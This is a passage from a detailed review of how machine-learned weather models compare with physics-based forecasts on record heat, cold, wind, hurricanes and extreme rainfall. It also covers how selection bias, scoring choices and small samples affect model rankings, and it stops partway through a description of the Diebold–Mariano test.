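Even an ideal conditional-mean forecast falls short of observed extremes, and Van Velthoven and colleagues proved that the shortfall can grow with the margin by which a record is broken. Suppose a town's record is 41 °C and, given everything known two days ahead, temperatures of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C are equally likely. The ideal conditional-mean forecast is their average, 40 °C. When the record is broken, the temperature is 42 or 44 °C, so the forecast is 3 °C too low on average. When the record is broken by more than 2 °C, the temperature is 44 °C and the forecast is 4 °C too low.

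The proof applies to one forecast situation at a time. Real error curves combine many places and dates, so the proof can't show how much of the learned models' error comes from selection. But it does mean a growing error alone isn't evidence of a cap.

It also leaves open why HRES's errors were smaller. Wessel and colleagues argue that a single physics-based run, unlike a forecast trained on squared error, is not pulled towards the mean, and that a test on observed records favours such a run. This explanation is incomplete. In the example, a forecaster who picked one of the five temperatures at random would also average 40 °C on days when the record fell, so the picks would be just as biased as the conditional mean. Their RMSE on those days would be larger, at 4.2 °C compared with 3.2 °C.

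Wessel and colleagues found that HRES's 2022 forecasts were above the IFS ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record heat cases. A random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be above the mean about half the time, so HRES did not behave like a random pick in 2022 either. Its advantage on observed records must therefore have other sources. HRES may contain better information about the coming weather, share errors with the analysis used as the truth, or forecast extremes more often in general.

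### The 2020 forecasts against a common reference

To separate some of these effects, Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the 2020 forecasts of HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They used a coarser 1.5° grid and records from 1979 to 2019, so they did not exactly repeat the original study. They picked out the observed records in one dataset, then measured the four models' errors against each dataset.

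The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts on the records found in ERA5, in °C for temperature and m/s for wind.

| Record | Truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
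| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For record heat and cold, all three learned models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when the same forecasts of the same cases were scored against HRES-fc0. The same reversal appeared across all days, so it is not specific to records.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. For heat, this compares GraphCast's 1.42 °C with HRES's 0.87 °C. The test favours HRES because the records came from ERA5. Only a third of ERA5's heat records in the rerun (2,548 of 7,754) were also records in HRES-fc0, so HRES often had to match a less extreme value than the learned models did.

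The original check with operational models avoids this problem because it used HRES-fc0 both to select the records and to score every model. But HRES-fc0 comes from the same physics-based system as HRES, so the two may share errors.

For wind, HRES had the lowest error on observed records with either dataset as the truth, and also when HRES-fc0 supplied the records. It kept its lead in forecasts five and ten days ahead. This is the most robust evidence for HRES, although the result partly reflects how often HRES forecasts very strong winds.

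Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, while the learned models forecast between 1,096 and 1,344. ERA5 contained 2,676 and HRES-fc0 5,096. With ERA5 as the truth, HRES caught 43% of the records, but only 25% of its forecast records occurred. FuXi caught 24%, and 70% of its forecast records occurred. A score computed only on observed records includes HRES's extra hits but not its extra false alarms.

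With HRES-fc0 as the truth, HRES again caught 43% of wind records, and half of the records it forecast occurred. The learned models caught only 12% to 13%. If the finer HRES-fc0 is closer to the actual wind, a forecaster who relied on their raw output for warnings would have missed most of the dangerous cases.

The check on jointly forecast records gave a different result in the rerun. When GraphCast and HRES both forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the lower RMSE against ERA5 (0.90 compared with 1.11 m/s), and the two were nearly equal against HRES-fc0. For heat, which model did better again depended on the dataset used as truth. This check is also incomplete because it leaves out every case in which only one of the models forecast a record, including false alarms issued by HRES alone.

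### What recalibration found in the same forecasts

Biegert and colleagues compared the information in the forecasts instead of their raw values. Suppose a model forecasts 37 °C before every day that reaches 40 °C, and lower temperatures before cooler days. Its raw forecasts never reach 40 °C, but a forecaster who knows this pattern can still use them to warn of extreme heat.

The researchers measured this information with a threshold-weighted version of the potential CRPS, which recalibrates each model's forecasts before scoring them. The threshold was the old record. They scored every model against ERA5, over oceans as well as land.

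In the main comparison, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. The variables were temperature, wind speed, sea-level pressure and daily precipitation. Zhang and colleagues had left out precipitation because of ERA5's errors. FuXi also did well in most settings. For values above the local 99th percentile, a less extreme threshold, FuXi was the best model in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%, where a case is one combination of place, variable and lead time. These shares count every case, whether or not the difference between models was statistically significant.

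This result is compatible with HRES having lower raw errors on observed records, because the recalibration removes a model's consistent underprediction. That underprediction would still mislead someone who used the raw forecasts without correcting them.

The recalibration is also fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring, including the new records. If forecasters fitted it to past data instead, it could assign probability only to values in those data. If they used the archive that defines the old records, every model would give a new record a probability of zero, and all models would get the same score. GraphCast's lead on records shows that its forecasts ranked the days well, but this method could not turn that ranking into a warning of an unprecedented temperature.

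Biegert and colleagues expected learned ensembles to beat physics-based ensembles on extremes, because GraphCast's recalibrated scores tracked the actual scores of the related ensemble GenCast. Zhang and colleagues expected the opposite. Two studies in October 2026 tested Biegert and colleagues' prediction.

### Learned ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the IFS ensemble, using HRES-fc0 as the truth. They scored the forecast probability that each land cell would break its 1979–2017 heat record, whether or not it did. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% lower than the IFS ensemble's (90% interval 23% to 26%), and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Statistically correcting the IFS ensemble with EMOS improved its score by only 14%.

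The raw IFS ensemble underestimated the probability of record heat. Records occurred 48% more often than its forecasts implied, compared with 3% less often for WeatherNext 2. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the observed records were hotter than all 50 IFS members, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all 64 WeatherNext 2 members.

One example is 19 July 2022, during the heat wave in which the United Kingdom first recorded 40 °C. As the day approached, the IFS ensemble's forecasts for London narrowed around temperatures that were too low. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member forecast a temperature below the one eventually observed. The learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value, but for Brussels they initially forecast too much heat.

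The share of missed records needs the same caution as the RMSE on observed records, because a forecaster can miss fewer records by predicting heat everywhere. With EMOS, the IFS ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast records too often and its Brier score was still clearly worse. The Brier score is therefore better evidence for WeatherNext 2 than the large difference in misses without EMOS.

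That difference also shrank when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against weather station observations. The learned ensembles missed 50% to 52% of station records, and the IFS ensemble missed 62% to 63%. Every ensemble missed more records at stations than on the grid because a station can be hotter than the average over its grid cell. The station results still support the learned models' lead, but they suggest that the learned ensembles are less reliable for a single place than the grid results imply.

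The baseline for records in this study ended in 2017, but Google had trained WeatherNext 2 on data up to 2021. Some temperatures that counted as records in 2022 could have already occurred at the same place between 2018 and 2021, and so been in its training data.

### How far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the baseline to 2021, the last training year of any model in their comparison. They then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps based on the standard deviation of that month's highest value across years. The most extreme threshold in their main comparison is two standard deviations beyond the record. If the old record is 38 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, that threshold is 41 °C.

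The main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, averaged over all cases. For heat two days ahead, measured against ERA5, the four learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the IFS ensemble with the threshold at the old record, and 55% to 62% better with it two standard deviations beyond. If the learned models' forecasts were capped near the old record, their advantage should have shrunk at the higher threshold.

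But with the old record as the threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days when no record was broken, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three models. When the full temperature distribution was scored only on days when a record was broken, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble.

For example, suppose one ensemble gives a 50% chance of a record on each of ten days, and a record falls on one of them. Its squared errors add up to 2.5. A second ensemble gives 40% on the day of the record and 20% on the other nine, for a total of 0.72. The second ensemble did slightly worse on the record itself but much better overall. Avoiding false alarms is a valuable skill, especially if each warning closes schools or fills emergency shelters, but it isn't evidence of a better forecast of the record itself.

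At the most extreme threshold, the IFS ensemble forecast record heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The learned models' growing advantage over it therefore came partly from its false alarms. The researchers suggest that differences between the IFS ensemble's climate and ERA5's may also contribute, because the thresholds were defined from ERA5. Wessel and colleagues had found that the same ensemble forecast records too rarely, but they used a different dataset as the truth, a finer grid and a threshold at the old record.

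Very few cases directly test forecasts of heat far beyond the old record. In 2022, ERA5 had 5,129 heat records on the study's land grid. Of these, 610 beat the old record by more than one standard deviation and only 28 by more than two, and several of those 28 may belong to one heat wave. On these 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's. Neither this result, which rests on so few cases, nor WeatherNext 2's large improvement in the overall score establishes which model is better at forecasting such extreme heat when it occurs.

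The cold results are stronger evidence of skill on the events themselves. At the deepest threshold, all four learned ensembles had lower errors than the IFS ensemble on the 203 observed cases. WeatherNext 2's average error beyond the threshold was about half that of the IFS ensemble (0.38 compared with 0.74 °C), and its overall score was 41.5% better. These cases also cluster in space and time, so they represent far fewer than 203 separate cold spells.

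For wind, whether a learned model beat the IFS ensemble depended on the model and the lead time. Two days ahead, with the threshold set at the old record, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 scored 16% to 19% better than the ensemble, while GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at the deepest threshold, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 each scored about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every threshold and lead time tested.

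When forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0 instead, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS ensemble on heat near the old record, although they mostly did better on heat that exceeded it by a wider margin. The most dependable result is therefore limited to record heat in 2022, for which learned ensembles tuned to the operational analysis gave better probabilities than the IFS ensemble when scored against that analysis or weather stations.

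### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A local record is a weak test of whether a model can forecast something absent from its training data. The United Kingdom had never recorded 40 °C before July 2022, but a model trained on the whole globe had seen many examples of such heat in southern Spain. Its training data may also have included similar weather patterns with slightly lower temperatures. To test extrapolation directly, researchers need to control what the model trains on.

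Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an early learned model that produces single forecasts, without the strongest tropical cyclones. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so the team removed every ERA5 map from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This cut about a quarter of the training maps and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above.

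They trained one version on the reduced data and another on the full data. They trained a third on data with the same number of maps removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept, to check whether a smaller training set alone would harm the forecasts. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, then ran all of them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which had pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5.

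The full version and the one with random cuts forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, although both made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version without strong cyclones, the storms' pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version weakened the storm instead of intensifying it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it would have led a forecaster to expect a moderate Category 3 storm at most. Yet it forecast cyclone tracks and everyday global weather about as well as the other versions, so ordinary average scores would not have revealed the problem.

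Choosing test storms because they reached Category 5 makes any forecast look too weak on average, but all the versions were tested on the same storms. The extra error of the version trained without strong cyclones therefore comes from removing those cyclones from the training data. This is much better evidence of failed extrapolation than errors that grow with the size of a local record, because selection alone can produce those errors.

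Two more versions of FourCastNet were trained without strong cyclones from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both forecast Category 5 storms in the missing basin much better than the version trained without any strong tropical cyclones. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the full version. FourCastNet could therefore apply some of what it learned in one basin to another.

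Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. They remained in every training set, often with pressures below 988 hPa, but they draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses instead of heat released by condensing vapour. The model had therefore seen such low pressures, but not in tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can transfer skill between similar kinds of storm.

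This helps explain why their model failed while learned ensembles succeeded on local heat records. A heat record in one place can resemble training examples from another, but the reduced training data contained no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. The experiment was also harder than most real cases because the test storms were far stronger than any left in the training data. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to behave similarly because those models learn in much the same way, but the study tested only FourCastNet. Nobody in this dispute has removed the strongest heat waves from a recent ensemble's training data and repeated the test.

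### What each side has established

Some of the researchers on opposite sides have since worked together. Biegert and colleagues describe a parallel study, co-authored by Zhang, of heat, cold and wind records in 2022. It compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. The study started all four models from the same analysis and scored their forecasts against it.

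HRES again did better on observed records. After recalibration, it was still the best model at short lead times but no longer led consistently at longer ones. When all cases were scored with a squared error that counts only values beyond the record, HRES was the worst model at longer lead times. The learned models were penalized mostly for missing records, and HRES for false alarms. The researchers attribute the changes in ranking mainly to how well each model's raw values were calibrated, not to how well it distinguished record days from others.

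HRES's short-range lead therefore holds up against the main objection to the original study, although HRES may still benefit from being scored against its own system's analysis. At longer range, whether HRES leads depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues make a strong case that forecasters should not rely on these learned models' raw values to judge whether a record will fall, particularly a wind record. Their evidence does not show that the models have a cap, and it does not extend to learned ensembles.

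The October studies show that learned ensembles can give better probabilities of record-breaking heat than the IFS ensemble. They cover one year, and the IFS ensemble has since moved to a finer grid. The evidence is too mixed or too limited to show which ensembles are better for wind, or for heat far beyond the old record. Zhang's group is now running its own evaluation of learned ensembles, according to Physics World.

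## What can the forecast of one hurricane show?

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm on 9 October 2026. About three days earlier, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had forecast the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the location. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service forecast landfall too far west, towards Mississippi or Louisiana, and at least 24 hours too late. Their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

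These comparisons come from a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported the analysis a week after the landfall. Wallace Hogsett founded HurriLab in June 2026 after years as the top science officer at the US National Hurricane Center, where he led the introduction of AI forecast models.

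HurriLab scored the tracks with the fair energy score, which applies the CRPS formula to distances on the map. The score is the members' average error minus half the average distance between them. If one member puts the storm's centre 100 km too far west and another puts it 100 km too far east, both quantities are 100 km, so the score is 0 km. If both put it 100 km too far west, the score is 100 km. "Fair" refers to a correction that stops large ensembles from scoring better merely because of their size.

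All current versions of DeepMind's model had nearly the same score and led at every forecast time. The learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service came next, and the two physics-based ensembles were far behind. These were live forecasts, so leakage can't explain the result. The agreement between learned models from three organisations also makes luck an unlikely explanation for the DeepMind model's score, although such models mostly train on similar reanalysis data and can share errors.

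However, the Hurricane Center's director, Michael Brennan, said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that DeepMind's model did worse on the same storm's intensity than the Center's official forecast, which blends several models.

A model's lead also depends on the baseline. Lowry's account of the HurriLab ranking includes only ensembles, so it shows DeepMind's model well ahead of raw physics-based forecasts but doesn't compare it with a consensus or the human forecasters. The HCCA consensus also pointed east. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that when the Center moved its forecast track eastwards on 7 October, the new track still lay west of both DeepMind's ensemble mean and the HCCA consensus.

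### Erin and Melissa

Hurricane Erin, in August 2025, was the first prominent live test of DeepMind's model. Lowry covered it in *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) for Local 10, a Miami television station, using error figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. For the first three days of the forecast, DeepMind's model had the lowest errors in track and intensity. Beyond three days, the US government's physics-based hurricane model, HAFS, was better.

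DeepMind's model had a low average error, but it made an important mistake in timing Erin's turn north and then out to sea. HCCA forecast the turn much better, even though its average error was higher.

This can happen because track error is a distance, and the same distance can mean different things. Suppose a storm is moving towards the coast at 20 km/h. A forecast that puts it on the right path but 100 km behind predicts landfall at the right town but five hours late. If the forecast instead puts the storm 100 km to one side, the time is right but the town is wrong. Meteorologists therefore split the total distance $d$ into an along-track part $a$ and a cross-track part $c$, with $d^2=a^2+c^2$ over short distances.

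Local 10 reported that HCCA had the better record on both parts, although its root mean squared distance was higher. These three figures can't all be root mean squares over the same set of forecasts, because the mean squares of the two parts add up to the mean square of the distance. HCCA's better record must have come from the forecasts around the turn or from some other kind of average. Either way, someone could have used Erin's forecasts to argue for DeepMind's model, HAFS or HCCA.

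Learned models also did well on Hurricane Melissa, later in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that they settled very early on Melissa's likely track and intensity. Before giving this example, he cautioned that "we don't like to point to a single model's success or failure" as a measure of a new tool's value. He added that traditional models had done better in other cases.

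The interviewer asked for a storm in which AI tools made the forecast significantly more accurate. Any storm that fits that description is a success, however many failures there were, so Melissa's appearance in the interview is almost no evidence of how often learned models improve forecasts.

### How a storm becomes an example

A storm chosen after the outcome is known can provide almost no evidence that a new model is better. Suppose the new model beats the old one on either 70% or 50% of storms, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. If someone names a storm in advance and the new model wins, the probability that its true rate is 70% rises from 50% to 58%, because a win is 1.4 times as likely at that rate. Now suppose someone instead looks back over ten storms and presents one that the new model won. Even a model that is no better than the old one will win at least one of ten independent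 storms 99.9% of the time, so this example leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%.

Isaias falls somewhere between these cases. It would probably have drawn attention whichever models had been right, because it was the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, it threatened the US coast, and Lowry had written about the disagreement between the models well before landfall. The size of the win is also informative, since small random differences can't easily explain an error of a whole day in the landfall time.

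But the winning margin for Isaias is a poor guide to the usual gap between the models. The physics-based ensembles had more than twice their normal track error, so an estimate of their average error based on this storm would be more than double the true value. News coverage rarely compares the models on storms that they all forecast well or all forecast badly.

Naming the best of many models has a similar effect. If eight equally good models forecast a storm, one will come first, and its developers can truthfully say so, but the chance that it comes first again in the next storm is only one in eight. This objection is stronger for Erin, when DeepMind's model was new, than for Isaias, when forecasters already regarded it as the leading model. If people single out a model before a storm and it then comes first, it has passed a small but real test.

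Even after choosing a storm and a model, an evaluator must still choose which forecasts and scores to report. A model run every six hours produces 12 forecasts in the three days before landfall. Scoring track, wind and pressure separately gives 36 possible comparisons for one storm. Rasp and colleagues wrote of their own benchmark that "no single metric or set of metrics" can fully describe a good forecast, and a map of one run shows much less than a benchmark does.

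*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies and describes several cases in which these choices matter. One study of the February 2021 North American freeze found that Microsoft's Aurora matched GFS, the main US physics-based model, one day ahead but was less accurate by day seven. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times. Both studies can be right, because they compared different models against different baselines, but neither supports a general statement about how learned models handled the freeze.

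Whether GraphCast or HRES better forecast the record rainfall in China's Henan province in July 2021 depends on the measure. GraphCast was better at forecasting where the rain would fall and, in runs from a few days before, how it would develop over time. HRES was better at forecasting the total rainfall, which GraphCast underestimated even in runs that started as the event began.

The last way to get an optimistic result is to leave failures unpublished. If a new model wins half its cases, and researchers publish its losses a quarter as often as its wins, 80% of the published cases will be wins. But the direction of this bias is hard to guess for learned weather models, because a striking failure by a well-known AI model is also easy to publish. Messori and colleagues found plenty of unfavourable case studies. They argue that the choice of cases, scores and reference data explains much of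 the apparent disagreement in the literature. According to one of the studies they reviewed, on severe thunderstorms, a single case can easily lead to a different conclusion from a larger sample.

### Harvey, and ten storms in India

Papers on rainfall models also use named storms as illustrations. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. The heading of the paper's section on unseen extremes names Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. The researchers kept the 96 most extreme storm windows by duration and peak intensity, including Harvey, out of the training data. For each window, StormGen generated 32 versions of the storm from its initial rainfall.

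The main evidence for the paper's claim is the full set of about 3,000 generated storms, which densely filled the range of duration and intensity that the researchers had cut from the training data and extended towards the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. This is good evidence that StormGen can produce storms beyond its training range. A good match for Harvey's rain over one river basin would be much weaker evidence, unless the other 95 windows gave similar results.

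Neither result measures forecasting skill. The researchers didn't give StormGen each storm's duration or intensity, but they set it to generate storms of an extreme type. A forecaster looking at the first hours of rain wouldn't know that the storm was of that type. The setting is reasonable for StormGen's purpose, which is to add plausible extremes to short rainfall records.

When Laxmi, the model trained on satellite rainfall, was tested on ten Indian storms, each of the three models compared came first for at least one storm at the 150 mm threshold. A figure showing only one storm could therefore have made any of them look best. Schmitt and colleagues reported the counts for all ten storms, so readers can see how typical each one is.

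### Storm Ciarán and the missing winds

A case study can be very useful for finding out what a model gets wrong. In an early example, *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues studied forecasts of the windstorm that killed at least 16 people in Europe in November 2023. They tested Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet. All four models are now old, but the method is still good. Each model started from the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, and the storm came after the period covered by their training data.

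The four learned models forecast Ciarán's track well two days ahead. They also placed the storm correctly relative to the jet stream, which drove its rapid growth, and reproduced the broad shape of its clouds and warm air. The storm's central pressure fell to 954 hPa in both ERA5 and ECMWF's live analysis. The learned models forecast 951 to 955 hPa, at least as close as the physics-based models' 950 to 953 hPa.

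All four learned models forecast winds that were too weak. At the storm's peak, the strongest wind near the surface was 34 m/s in the live analysis and 30 m/s in ERA5. HRES forecast 36 m/s, and the other physics-based models forecast between 30 and 40 m/s. The learned models forecast only 25 or 26 m/s. A test that scored only track and central pressure would not have detected this error.

The shortfall in wind speed leads to a proportionally larger shortfall in estimated loss, because loss estimates often use the cube of the amount by which gusts exceed a local threshold. If the threshold is 20 m/s and these wind speeds are treated as gusts, a forecast of 25.5 m/s implies about 6% of the loss implied by 34 m/s.

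Charlton-Perez and colleagues then looked for the cause of the weak winds. The coarse ERA5 grid on which the models had trained can't be the full explanation, because physics-based forecasts from the ERA5 system, at similar resolution, did not have the same problem. Models trained on squared error also smooth out their forecasts when the storm's position is uncertain. This should have mattered less at shorter range, but one day ahead, the learned models' strongest winds about a kilometre above the ground were still 4 to 8 m/s below the 48 to 50 m/s in ERA5 and the IFS forecast.

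In Ciarán, a warm front with a sharp change in temperature across it bent back around the storm's centre, and some of the strongest winds blew near the front's tip. None of the learned models reproduced this sharp front. The researchers also checked whether the models had broken the physical balance between pressure and wind, but found no clear evidence of that. They thought it more likely that the forecast pressure patterns were not steep or curved enough in the right places.

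Choosing a storm for its violent winds tends to make forecasts look too weak. But the physics-based models forecast the same storm and mostly got its winds about right, so the choice of storm can't explain the difference between them and the four learned models. The study is therefore strong evidence that the learned models failed on this storm. As the researchers said, finding out whether the failure was systematic would require more storms.

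Charlton-Perez and colleagues also called it premature to rank the four learned models on one case, and used the differences between them to form hypotheses. For example, GraphCast did better than the others at forming the pocket of warm air at the storm's centre. The researchers suggested that this might be because its network passes information across several mesh sizes at once. Testing the idea would require versions of one model with and without that feature.

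Later case studies have found the same combination of a good track and weak winds or poor intensity. Messori and colleagues cite two, on Hurricane Helene in 2024 and Typhoon Bebinca. For Helene, three learned models matched GFS on the track but forecast winds that were too weak. Such cases make a general weakness more plausible, but they don't show how common or large it is. DeepMind's good intensity forecasts for Erin show that it doesn't affect every learned model in every storm. Some of the Ciarán team later studied intensity biases in mid-latitude cyclones across the Northern Hemisphere, in work cited by *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts of AI weather models* (2026).

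### Dubai's rain of April 2024

One event can also refute a claim that something is impossible. On 16 April 2024, more rain fell around Dubai than at any time in any learned model's training data. In ERA5, the 12-hour total averaged over a square 100 km wide was 60 mm, and the highest such total there in the training data was 33 mm. A learned model that could never forecast more than the local maximum in its training data would have forecast at most 33 mm.

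Two of the three models that Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* went well beyond it. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. Picking this event after the fact doesn't weaken the refutation, since one real counterexample is enough. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because both models forecast the rain at the right time and place, with a matching weather pattern.

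For the third model, FuXi, the answer depended on the start time. Its five-day forecast peaked at about 25 mm and its one-day forecast at 44 mm. The five-day forecast alone would have suggested a cap at the local maximum, which the one-day forecast would not. Sun and colleagues attributed most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing, which gets worse with lead time in FuXi, rather than to the rarity of the event.

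They then used the event to test whether the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. The researchers call the second explanation translocation. The training data did contain such storms, and the wettest comparable one between 20°N and 50°N had brought 126 mm in 12 hours.

To tell the two apart, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in the training data at 30 mm per 12 hours for all similar storms outside the Dubai area, left the Dubai data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the result. The peak in its Dubai forecast fell to just over 30 mm, whereas the forecast should have stayed the same if GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms. The altered model still forecast the pressure and wind pattern correctly, and its average scores over 72 forecasts from 2024 hardly changed.

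This is convincing evidence that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai depended on what it had learned from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data paired the winds and moisture of very wet storms with false, low rainfall totals. Training on these data taught the model that such conditions never bring more than 30 mm, so even a model able to extrapolate might have failed. A cleaner test would remove the strong storms altogether and train from scratch, as the same group had done with FourCastNet and tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, but retraining GraphCast from scratch required too much computation.

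GraphCast's success in Dubai also didn't mean it was good at forecasting extreme rain. Sun and colleagues looked at the five wettest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included even wetter storms. Selecting storms by their observed rain exaggerates such a shortfall, but GraphCast also produced very heavy rain too rarely across all the group's forecasts for April 2024.

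The study can't show whether learned models forecast the Dubai rain better than physics-based ones, because it didn't analyse any physics-based forecasts. ECMWF analysed some in Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. From ten days ahead, the average of the IFS ensemble was consistently at or above the highest value in a large set of past forecasts for the time of year. The learned AIFS picked up the signal one or two days later, and an early ensemble version of it was about a day and a half behind. The physics-based ensemble therefore gave the earlier warning on this event, the reverse of what happened with Isaias, so ranking the two kinds of model on one event alone would contradict a ranking based on the other.

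The Dubai rain also could not show whether the forecast probabilities were right. Even in the last forecast before the event, the IFS ensemble members ranged from 20 to almost 200 mm for the day. The gauge at Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm, within that range, but an ensemble running from 0 to 300 mm would have contained it too. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 150 mm, it isn't proved wrong by a total on either side of that threshold, so checking calibration takes many forecasts.

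## How many storms does a reliable ranking need?

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts a week can add more than 20 scores to a comparison of two models. Those scores are much weaker evidence than 20 scores from 20 different storms. If one of a model's forecasts is wrong about the high-pressure area that steers a hurricane, the next several will probably be wrong in a similar way.

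### Why 20 forecasts of one storm count as two

Suppose two models forecast the same storm $n$ times, and $d_i$ is the difference between their errors in forecast $i$. If every difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of differences has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $m$ independent differences would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

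$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts of one storm count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent cases. Running the models more often would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here. Two forecasts for each of ten storms, also 20 in total, would count as about 13.

The correlation in this formula is between the differences, not between the errors. A storm that is hard for both models makes all their errors large without necessarily favouring either one. In real data the correlation falls as forecasts get further apart in time, so the formula, which uses a single value of $r$, is only a rough guide.

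### How often the better model loses

Suppose one model's true average track error is 10 nautical miles (about 19 km) smaller than another's, but the difference varies between storms with a standard deviation of 40 nautical miles. The table assumes that the differences are normally distributed and that each storm contributes one independent value.

| Storms in the sample | Chance that the better model loses | Chance of a statistically significant lead |
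|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 10 | 21% | 12% |
| 20 | 13% | 20% |
| 30 | 9% | 28% |
| 126 | 0.3% | 80% |

The last column uses the usual 5% level, at which two equally good models would appear to differ in one test out of 20. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead $\delta$ when the spread between storms is $\sigma$, the required number of storms is about

$$N=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

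With $\sigma=40$ and $\delta=10$, this gives 126 storms. An average Atlantic season has 14 named storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the test would take nine years. The developers would have replaced both models long before then. A lead of 20 nautical miles would need only 32 storms, so a season or two can establish only a large lead.

The spread of 40 nautical miles is an assumption. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page provides the errors of individual official forecasts from 1970 to 2025, which can be used to calculate how much those errors vary between storms. But the formula uses the spread of the difference between two models' errors, and calculating that also requires the second model's forecasts of the same storms.

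### Pairs, blocks of storms and repeated tests

Some storms are much harder to forecast than others. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Center's average error in five-day Atlantic forecasts of maximum wind was 50% larger in 2025 than over the previous five years. The error of a simple baseline that uses only climatology and persistence was 90% larger, so the Center's skill relative to that baseline improved from 32% to 46%. If one model's errors came from 2025 and another's from 2024, the difference between them would mostly reflect how hard the storms were to forecast.

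A paired comparison avoids this by using only forecasts that both models made for the same storms and times. The evaluator subtracts one model's error from the other's in each case and averages the differences, so difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. Suppose each model's error varies between storms with a standard deviation of 60 nautical miles, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of their difference is then 60 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 38 nautical miles. If the models forecast separate sets of storms, each would need five times as many storms for the same precision.

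Pairing does not remove the correlation between successive forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, includes it in the estimate of uncertainty. For $n$ paired differences with average $\bar d$, the test statistic is

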